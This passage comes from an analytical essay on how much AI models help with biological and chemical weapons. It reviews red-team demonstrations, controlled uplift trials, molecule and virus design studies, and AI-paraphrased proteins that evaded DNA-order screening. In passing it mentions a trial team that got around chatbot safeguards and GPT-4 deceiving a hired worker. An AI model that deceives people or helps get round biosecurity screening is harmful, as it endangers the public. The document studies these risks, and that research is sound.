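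The exercise soon reached a much wider audience, but some of the caveats were lost. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) said on 16 June that genetic engineering and AI together had "dramatically reduced the skills, money and time needed to engineer a catastrophe", which an hour of questions and answers could not have established. The article also said that designing a virus on a screen is different from making one in a laboratory, and that many leaders in the life sciences considered AI a distraction from the ordinary failures of the Covid-19 response. The headlines were less careful, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* quotes one from Vox, "ChatGPT could make bioterrorism horrifyingly easy".

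Two US senators cited the exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, to look into AI and biological weapons, according to Science|Business. In the same article, Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists said that the average person lacks laboratory skills that take several years to acquire. Oliver Crook, who develops biological design tools at Oxford, was less worried about high school students than about scientists with doctorates who use chatbots to enter fields they don't know, a group the exercise didn't test.

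### A box and a hackathon

Esvelt also helped prepare a demonstration for officials in 2023. According to Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help making a pathogen, put the unassembled materials into test tubes and packed them in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting. The colleague was evidently Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him arriving with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube.

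Officials probably found the box memorable, but it was weaker evidence than the classroom exercise. The person asking the questions was a genetic engineer who could tell good answers from bad ones, and nobody assembled anything. The expert's success in getting the materials reflects the controls on their sale at least as much as it reflects the chatbot's abilities.

In October, Esvelt's group examined the open release of model weights, the subject of Harris's argument with Zuckerberg. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes a hackathon in which 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours questioning Llama 2 and a version of it without safeguards. None obtained information that the group judged sufficient, although it thought one came close. The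 group concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to obtain such weapons, however good the original safeguards were, but granted that open release of current models "arguably" did not yet do more harm than good.

### Where the citations led

By the autumn, policy papers were citing these demonstrations as support for restrictions on open models. In November a writer using the name 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, 2023) on the forum LessWrong. The essay examined every source on biological risk in one such paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn looked for evidence that a language model would provide something people could not easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information was what stopped them from making a weapon.

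1a3orn found almost no such evidence. The best was the AI company Anthropic's summary of its own tests, and nobody outside the company could see the data. The rest relied on the classroom exercise. For instance, the policy paper cited both Soice and colleagues, who reported the exercise, and Sandbrink's article, which used it to support one point and otherwise offered reasoning without experiments. The two citations therefore involved only one experiment.

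Claims also grew stronger as writers repeated them. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the May statement on extinction, cited the exercise in a paper on catastrophic risks as evidence that chatbots could provide "step-by-step instructions" for creating deadly pathogens. But the students had never asked a chatbot to take them through a procedure. The open-sourcing paper cited OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 could rework some harmful compounds as a sign that models reduce the need for expertise. OpenAI had written that those compounds were available online, which 1a3orn took as evidence, if anything, that the model added little to what people could already find there. 1a3orn drew that conclusion too quickly and did not discuss OpenAI's comparison with search engines. That comparison was thin, but it was the only evidence in any of these demonstrations about what the model added.

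1a3orn also objected that the research could hardly have produced a reassuring result. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that chatbots give novices serious help beyond what the internet offers. An exercise like the one at MIT might produce alarming answers 95% of the time if chatbots do give such help, and 90% of the time if they don't, because much of the same material is online. Alarming answers should therefore raise the person's estimate only to about 21%. Now suppose a controlled comparison would come out positive 80% of the time if the help was real and 5% of the time if it was not. A positive result would then raise the estimate from 20% to 80%.

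The part of the essay most likely to offend was about funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder concerned about risks from AI, had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where several authors of both MIT papers worked, at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI and at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety. Sandbrink had received a $77,000 grant. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Either Open Philanthropy was honestly curious and the researchers it funded had unfortunately left out the control groups, or it had got the citations it wanted. The truth might lie between the two.

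Commenters under the essay thought this unfair. One, who worked at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy, said the funder had almost never asked it for anything specific. The same commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, which included a researcher 1a3orn had cited for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle. The funding pattern is a reason to check the work carefully, but the lack of control groups would be just as serious with a different funder.

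In a later academic review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar verdict. They called the research on AI and biological risk "nascent", often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. They said the classroom exercise lacked a "critical baseline", and found that studies comparing chatbots with the internet had not shown a statistically significant increase in risk. They wanted researchers to consider every step between an idea and a release. Four of the 13 reviewers had an interest in the question because they worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop language models. But the criticism about the baseline doesn't depend on who made it, and one author whose work they may have been criticising had already accepted it.

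### The reply from the authors

One of the hackathon paper's authors replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science* that the team had discussed adding a group with only a search engine but decided against it. The author agreed that such a group would have made the study much more rigorous, and that the paper did not show current open models significantly increasing the risk from non-experts. This was a large concession, because many readers had taken the MIT work to show such an increase.

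The author still defended the claim about future models. On this view, a language model is useful because it works like a cheap expert tutor, even if the underlying facts are already in a library. The author asked whether the sceptics would bet that language models would have roughly no effect on drug development or general biology over the next three to ten years. Anyone who refused would need to explain why weapons were different.

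It was a good question, and by 2026 few people would take the bet. But an AI that tutors everyone in biology isn't necessarily a special danger. One commenter who favoured open models accepted that AI would help with weapons, as electric lighting and paper do, but wanted evidence that it helped more with weapons than with other work. Another replied that the better comparison was between attack and defence. A technology that speeds up both equally could still be disastrous if an attack needs to succeed only once. 1a3orn objected that the argument about tutors could have been made about search engines. If Google had arrived in 2020, someone could have written that it simplified the scientific literature for non-experts and made dangerous projects look feasible.

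The two sides also disagreed about which models were at issue. Commenters quoted a footnote in the open-sourcing paper saying that its authors did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to this, but replied that the paper supported its claims by discussing models at some indefinite point in the future, yet recommended policies for governments to start on now.

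A SecureBio employee added that people who study biological weapons often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. An outsider who reads only published papers will therefore underestimate their reasons. The employee acknowledged that outsiders also cannot correct someone who has misread a secret example. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information should pay trusted opponents to examine its work. That seems a fair demand, since an expert can review evidence in confidence.

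The broadest defence of the demonstrations was that waiting for proof is itself risky. Soice and colleagues argued that developers should not rely on better safety training alone, because the harm from failure in pandemic biology "is arguably too high to take chances". A commenter under 1a3orn's essay made the same case for the hackathon, and thought that even a flawed study justified temporary regulation while researchers built better tests. A controlled study takes months, a company can release a model in the meantime, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

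This is a reasonable way to think about a rare disaster, but the demonstrations themselves give it little support. The person in the earlier example, who started with a 20% chance of serious danger, had good reason to take precautions before the students began, and hardly any more reason an hour later. The case for precaution depends on the basis for the 20% estimate and on how burdensome each precaution is. Testing a model before release is a fairly small burden, so even a modest chance of danger can justify it. Permanently banning open release would be a much larger burden and would need better evidence. The commenter had asked only for temporary rules, but 1a3orn did not believe they would stay temporary, because regulators avoid risk and some campaigners already wanted the limits to become stricter over time.

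## Do people with a chatbot do better than people with only the internet?

Almost none of the 2023 demonstrations had a comparison group, so they could not show whether people with a chatbot do better than people with only the internet. In a controlled trial, researchers give everyone the same task, randomly choose who gets the chatbot, and ideally have judges mark the results without knowing who had one. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be more motivated or better at research, which would make the chatbot seem more helpful than it is.

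Luck can still put more of the skilled people in one group. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the chatbot made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value doesn't show that the chatbot was useless, since the trial may have had too few people to detect a difference.

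### RAND's twelve teams

RAND ran the first trial of this kind on biological weapons in the summer of 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and planned a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, and the other two also had a chatbot. The trial used two unnamed chatbots. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per person. RAND tried to give each team a strategist, a member with experience in biology and a member who knew language models.

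Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that a plan with one very low score would rate badly overall. One team with a chatbot got 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology. Its combined score was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

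The teams with chatbots did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, averaging 3.30 against 3.52, but the p-value was 0.64, so the gap could easily be luck. The judges did not consider any of the plans good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the language models of the time.

Their figures also show that a dozen teams can rule out very little. The standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the observed gap from the true one, is about 0.45 points. With so few teams, the true effects that fit the data extend about 2.2 standard errors, or one point, to either side of the result, from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would have been an improvement of more than a fifth on the internet-only average.

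Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point. That is slightly generous, because if the true gain had been exactly one point, the measured gap would have fallen short of significance about half the time by chance. They estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. This also looks too low, because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Ten times as many teams would cut it to about a third, and they needed to cut it to about a fifth.

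The problem is worse if success is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team with only the internet has a 5% chance of writing a workable plan, and a chatbot doubles this to 10%. The chance that every team fails is then 81% for the four internet-only teams (0.95⁴) and 43% for the eight chatbot teams (0.9⁸). In about 35% of such trials, all twelve teams would fail, and the results would show no difference between the two groups.

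RAND tested the chatbots with their safeguards on, which also limits what the result shows. One of the two refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. A member of one team complained that this chatbot "was hard to even use as a research assistant". The trial therefore measured how much those products helped teams in 2023, and a model without safeguards might have helped more.

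The differences between teams were much larger than any effect of the chatbots. RAND added three teams with chatbots to one scenario. Two of them had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among the fifteen. The third was skilled at getting around safeguards and got the highest score, 5.24. But RAND credited this team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. The team also started late, so only four judges scored its plan, and they skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

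Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND was less careful in its announcement, stating that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Matthew Walsh (2024), who quoted that statement in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it might overstate the findings of a study that had looked only at planning.

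### OpenAI's hundred participants

A larger trial followed the same month. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports on 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A randomly chosen half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of making a biological threat, and typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the questions and marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

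On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make either group measurably faster, and participants with and without it found the questions about equally hard. OpenAI found that none of the differences was statistically significant and described the benefit as "at most a mild uplift".

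The experts gained more than the students, but the trial can't show whether this was because of their training or because they used a less restricted model. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time struggling with its safeguards. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups, partly because the students were older and better educated than it had expected.

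The dispute over this trial was about the statistics. OpenAI compared the groups separately on each question and each measure, and running so many tests raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers run twenty independent tests on a useless chatbot, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.5%. OpenAI applied this correction and found no statistically significant differences. In a footnote, it added that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only thing it tested.

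Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, thought the footnote undermined the reassuring conclusion. The correction is meant for researchers who try out many unrelated ideas and report whichever one works. He argued that OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with one test on the combined scores. He called the correction "needless and inappropriate", but assumed it was an honest mistake.

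Marcus was right on the main point, that splitting one question into many small tests and then requiring stronger evidence from each makes it easy to miss a real effect. OpenAI partly agreed, noting that the usual methods guard against false alarms, while missing an effect may be far worse in tests for danger. But the choice of test changes only whether the result counts as significant. The measured gain for experts is still 0.88 points, and a significant result would show that this gain was probably real, but not that it was large enough to be dangerous.

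Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. On all five questions, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to a coin landing the same way five times, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same people answered all five questions, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every one. He also cited one question on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. Even if GPT-4 were no help, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to it about 17% of the time on a single question, and more often on at least one of five. His proposal to settle the matter with a larger group of experts and a single test announced in advance was sound.

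Neither side could say how many points would be dangerous. OpenAI treated 8 out of 10 as worrying but said setting a threshold needed more work. Walsh noted that someone who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones, so a nearly correct answer with an early mistake could score about the same as a hopeless one. Completeness might have improved partly because chatbots write at length, while people often leave out details they have found. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous information was already online. Since bioterrorism has still been rare, it thought laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the main obstacles.

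### Higher scores, flawed plans

In 2024, OpenAI reported that its new o1-preview model was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack, which it had not found for earlier models, according to *OpenAI says o1-preview can't meaningfully help novices make chemical and biological weapons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post questions whether the tests supported OpenAI's other conclusion, that the model couldn't meaningfully help novices. Novices would probably also need coaching in the laboratory.

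The system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported the biggest gain in a developer's own trial. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25% (±13 points) and people with Opus 4 averaged 63% (±13 points), a ratio of 2.53. The ratio for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was 1.70.

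Anthropic had calculated that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but so close that the company decided it could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards. This caution was reasonable because the groups were so small. If the margins describe the uncertainty of the two averages, the true ratio could, at the extremes, be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6. If they describe the spread between individual participants, the range is narrower but still extends above 2.8.

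Every participant in the same trial made at least one critical failure, including those with Opus 4. Anthropic's later post, *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), reports that plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures than the others. But one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, so a better written plan does not necessarily have a better chance of success.

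Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, and the writer's chance of getting each one right equals the average score. With the chatbot, at 63%, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.63 to the tenth power, or about 1%. With only the internet, at 25%, it is about one in a million. The chatbot would make success about 10,000 times as likely, even though the average score is only 2.5 times as high. Still, 99 of every 100 plans written with it would fail. This calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, and they may not be. If the chatbot gets the same step wrong for everyone, none of the plans will work.

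Someone must then carry out the plan. Mouton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said that planning to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one. Anthropic likewise called written trials much weaker substitutes for real attempts, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

Few developers had run even one trial of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 was 18 months old by then.

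### Models that outscore virologists

Testing the model itself is cheaper than testing people who use it. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, covers practical problems in virology laboratories and compares models' answers with those of specialists. The version described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

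In its hardest form, the test gives a mark only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect one. A question with five statements has 32 possible answers, so someone guessing would be right about 3% of the time. Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the best model in the original study outscored 94% of the virologists. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or language models. Their low average therefore reflects strict marking and working alone under time pressure, and doesn't mean they solve only a fifth of the problems they meet at work.

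By May 2025, every Claude model that Anthropic reported on had scored above the experts' average, so the company regarded the test as too easy to measure further progress. But the test does not measure uplift, because nobody uses the model to carry out a task. *Beam Model Technical Report* says it measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end.

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mostly at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave this exam and seven other sets of tasks to novices with and without chatbots. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with a chatbot and without one. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer computer task. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored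 27.7% with chatbots and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. The novices with chatbots also beat the experts on two of the three other sets where a comparison was possible.

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues described novices with chatbots as 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% range of 2.63 to 6.87. But that figure compares odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. After statistical adjustment, chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a large effect, but only ten people answered the written questions, so the result depends heavily on who they were.

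The one exception among the eight sets was a long virology exercise, on which novices without chatbots scored 58% and those with them scored 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper for this exercise. They suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source, and left only the reading. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is tentative. But it suggests that much of the chatbots' help on the other sets came from finding and selecting information, as sceptics like Zuckerberg might expect, though the chatbots plainly did this better than a search engine.

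The chatbots often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, novices using chatbots scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that people were not using the models as well as they could. A novice's score on a written exam therefore depends partly on whether they copy down the chatbot's good answers, and laboratory work requires more than that.

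### Novices in a laboratory

Anthropic ran a laboratory trial first, in 2024. Eight people followed biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped, but the procedures were simple, everyone did surprisingly well, and a trial of eight people could have detected only a huge effect.

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five harmless tasks that stood in for stages of work with viruses. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the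 other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and assessors marked the samples without knowing whose they were.

On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

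When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people without chatbots would succeed, and 40.4% of those with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Five people succeeded without chatbots, and even if ten had succeeded with them, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

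The individual tasks had higher success rates and showed more signs that chatbots helped. In a cell-growing exercise, 68.8% of people with chatbots succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But this was one of several comparisons, which raises the chance of a false positive, and leaving out people who missed sessions can make the groups less alike. The chatbot group also finished this exercise about six days sooner.

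Because successes were so few, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is less trustworthy than one planned in advance, but it uses far more of the data. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the chatbot group than in the internet-only group. The chatbots of mid-2025 probably helped novices somewhat, but are unlikely to have made them several times as successful.

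The trial left out some of the largest obstacles in a real project, such as acquiring the materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic co-sponsored the work, provided part of the money. The forum had a seat on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design.

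### Why exams and laboratories disagree

A model can complete a written test by itself, but in a laboratory the novice has to do the physical work. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Hong and colleagues cite a similar concern from Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), that question sets don't test the hands-on skill needed to carry out a procedure.

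Exam questions are also better than a novice's questions, because experts write them with the correct terms and the relevant facts, and a novice may not know which facts are relevant. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the people with chatbots never uploaded a picture, although much laboratory work depends on what things look like. But the people who used chatbots more did not succeed more often on the cell exercise, so asking more questions was evidently not enough.

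Mistakes also matter more in laboratory work than on a written test, because one wrong material can ruin an experiment. On a task that involved analysing genetic sequences and choosing materials, the models often gave wrong answers. The chatbot group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less useful, while people without them increasingly believed that a chatbot would have helped.

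*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the chatbots and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. Tacit knowledge, or skill that cannot be put into words, was therefore not the only barrier. Better models would change little if the novices failed because they lacked such skill, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley might expect, but they can reduce errors in advice. The study found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

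Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they and their co-authors argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is poor protection. The trial gives them some support. Even without a chatbot, many more novices than expected learned to keep cells alive, which Hong and colleagues had thought would depend heavily on skills usually learned from a mentor. But the low success rate on the core tasks shows that a motivated beginner in a well-stocked laboratory still usually fails, at least within eight weeks.

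### How quickly the results age

Findings that a model gave little or no help go out of date fastest. RAND tested chatbots from the summer of 2023, and OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from that June. Anthropic reported that within a year Claude went from scoring below virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring comfortably above them. In Anthropic's planning trial, the ratio rose from 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, to 2.53 for Opus 4, released that May.

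Anthropic presented its planning trial as an important update to RAND's result because the models had improved so much. The models had improved, but the trials also differed in design. RAND's teams had experienced members, several weeks and chatbots that refused questions, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model without safeguards. Two years of progress in the models therefore can't alone explain the difference between RAND's result (0.22 points lower) and Anthropic's (two and a half times higher).

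The laboratory trial is also becoming dated. Most of its models were out by June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warned that their figures might not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because specialised biology models had already improved on some of the weaknesses they saw and people were getting better at using chatbots. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models, novices and tasks of that summer, and may not hold for the models of late 2026.

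The trial's findings about people may hold for longer. Beginners will probably still need time to learn manual techniques and still sometimes miss wrong answers, even if those become rarer. Rodriguez and colleagues studied written advice, but better advice leads to more success only if novices can follow it. Researchers would have to test that by giving a new group of novices the newer models in a laboratory. They would need many more than 153 participants if success remains as rare as it was in 2025.

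## Can AI models for chemistry and biology design dangerous agents?

The trials with novices tested chatbots as advisers on work that scientists already know how to do. Designing something new is a different ability, and most of the public evidence about it comes from specialised models rather than chatbots. Some design drug molecules, others design proteins, and the newest design whole genomes. These designs exist only on a computer until somebody makes them and tests whether they behave as predicted. In the best-known studies of poisons and toxins, researchers did not make the designs. Researchers have made and tested AI-designed viruses, but only ones that infect bacteria.

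### Forty thousand molecules

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute cited a case involving Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for drugs. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland had asked the company to talk about how people might misuse such software. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers' admission that "the thought had never previously struck us". To prepare the talk, the company set its software to look for toxic molecules, which it normally avoided. Within hours, it had proposed 40,000 of them, including a known nerve agent and some that it rated as even more toxic.

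*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) presented the result as a warning to people in the field. Two of the four authors worked for the company. The molecules were chemicals, which cannot multiply or spread from person to person as a germ can, and the researchers neither made nor tested any of them. King's College London calls the 40,000 molecules "highly toxic", but Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* more accurately says that the software "predicted" they would be potent.

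Even good software can be wrong about most of the molecules it flags. For example, if one molecule in a thousand is toxic enough to count, and the software flags 90% of those but also 1% of the rest, a search of a million molecules will produce 900 correct hits and about 10,000 false ones. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because finding out would mean making the molecules. The known nerve agent on the list suggests that the search covered the right area, but it is little evidence about the other 39,999 molecules.

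To turn a molecule that is actually toxic into a weapon, someone has to make enough of it without poisoning themselves, keep it from breaking down, and get it to the intended victims. The software in this case helped with none of that. Extra candidate molecules help only with finding a poison, which was already easy, and a shortage of poisons has not been what held attackers back. Chemists had known for decades about the nerve agent that Aum Shinrikyo released in Tokyo.

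Urbina and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that many companies make chemicals to order, with few checks on new toxic substances, so an attacker might be able to buy some of the missing skill. They were also thinking of hostile states, which employ chemists and might find a list of new candidates useful. Their recommendations were modest. They wanted conferences and funders to discuss misuse, universities to give science students better ethical training, and somebody to set up a hotline for reporting suspicious work. They also suggested that developers let outsiders use a model through a controlled interface, and release its code and data only on request.

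The Future of Life Institute cited the case to show that malicious people can misuse AI, and the case does support that point. But the institute said the model could generate "novel biochemical weapons", although it had generated only candidate molecules. The next two examples in the institute's paragraph were about GPT-4 tricking a hired worker and a man who killed himself after talking to a "GPT clone", so a reader could easily think that all three involved the same technology.

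The drug model was not a language model, and GPT-4 was not built to search for molecules. OpenAI's testers had been unable to get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances. The case was therefore direct evidence of the risk from specialised software, but only a reason to suspect a similar risk from models like GPT-4. It would become more relevant to language models if later ones learned to do the same work, or to operate the specialised software for someone who could not.

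### Working viruses that infect only bacteria

In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used genome language models to design genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and then built the designs. These models learn from genetic sequences much as a language model learns from text. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which appeared that September, reports the first working bacteriophage genomes designed by such models.

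The team built nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked, according to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes scientific research. That is about one in 19. At that rate, a team would need to build about 55 designs for a 95% chance that at least one works. If the rate fell to one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000. CAS concludes that the main barrier to using such viruses in medicine is now building and testing them, more than computing, because as genomes get longer, the number of designs a team has to try rises far faster than the computing needed to model them.

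Pappas, in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses*, reports that the new viruses were more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages and dangerous to only one species of bacterium. A mixture of them killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the researchers based their designs, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses did not. People want AI tools that can design such viruses because doctors might one day use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

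The main safety measure was to exclude viruses that infect plants or animals from the training data of the model that designed the viruses. This matters more than it would for a chatbot because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out, biological models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request. But Pappas notes that such precautions were largely voluntary. The model is also open-source, and other researchers have already adapted it to new tasks, so the original team's restraint doesn't bind everyone who uses it. When the study came out in *Science* in August 2026, the team called for more effective biosecurity.

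It is uncertain how far the result applies to viruses that infect people. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, told Pappas that scientists should be "very cautious about extending this work" to viruses that infect more complex life, and should not do so yet without safeguards. Allison Berke of RAND said that nobody knows how quickly an early ability to design viruses would become a complete one, or whether it would take six months or a year. The study shows that a model can propose a whole working virus, which was still an open question in 2023. The team deliberately avoided finding out whether a model can propose one that makes people ill.

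### A gap in the checks on DNA orders

A design for a protein or a virus becomes physical when somebody makes the DNA for it. Scientists often order DNA from specialist companies, many of which check that customers aren't asking for something dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists calls this screening "a durable defense at the digital-physical boundary". The screening doesn't depend on which AI model produced the design or whether that model had safeguards.

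Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann wanted to know whether the screening would still work against designs made with AI. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source protein design software to produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, more than 75,000 of them according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. They found that the screening software often failed to flag these versions.

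The researchers worked only in computer simulation, so they could not say how many of the altered proteins would still have been harmful. A version that gets past the screening but no longer works is no use to an attacker. The study showed a weakness in the screening, but it would be wrong to count the 75,000 altered proteins as new toxins, or the 40,000 molecules of 2022 as chemical weapons.

Unlike the 2022 team, the researchers had a fix ready when they published. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary of the work, describes how they tested the screening and developed updates for it with four companies that make DNA. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that they worked quietly for ten months and that their update went out to DNA companies around the world. They borrowed this approach from computer security, where researchers often fix a flaw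 before announcing it. Wittmann and colleagues report that the update greatly improved detection of the altered proteins most likely to keep their function.

The repair was not permanent, and Horvitz expected people to find further weaknesses, including some unrelated to proteins. An update also protects only the companies that install it. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* said that most screening was still voluntary and that standards differed between companies.

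### Tools for experts, or for anyone with an agent?

Specialists carried out all three studies. They knew which software to use, how to run it and which of its proposals to throw away. That fits Sandbrink's expectation that design tools would mainly help skilled groups. The tools seem to be improving gradually. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats, found "steady, incremental progress" in its review of spring 2026.

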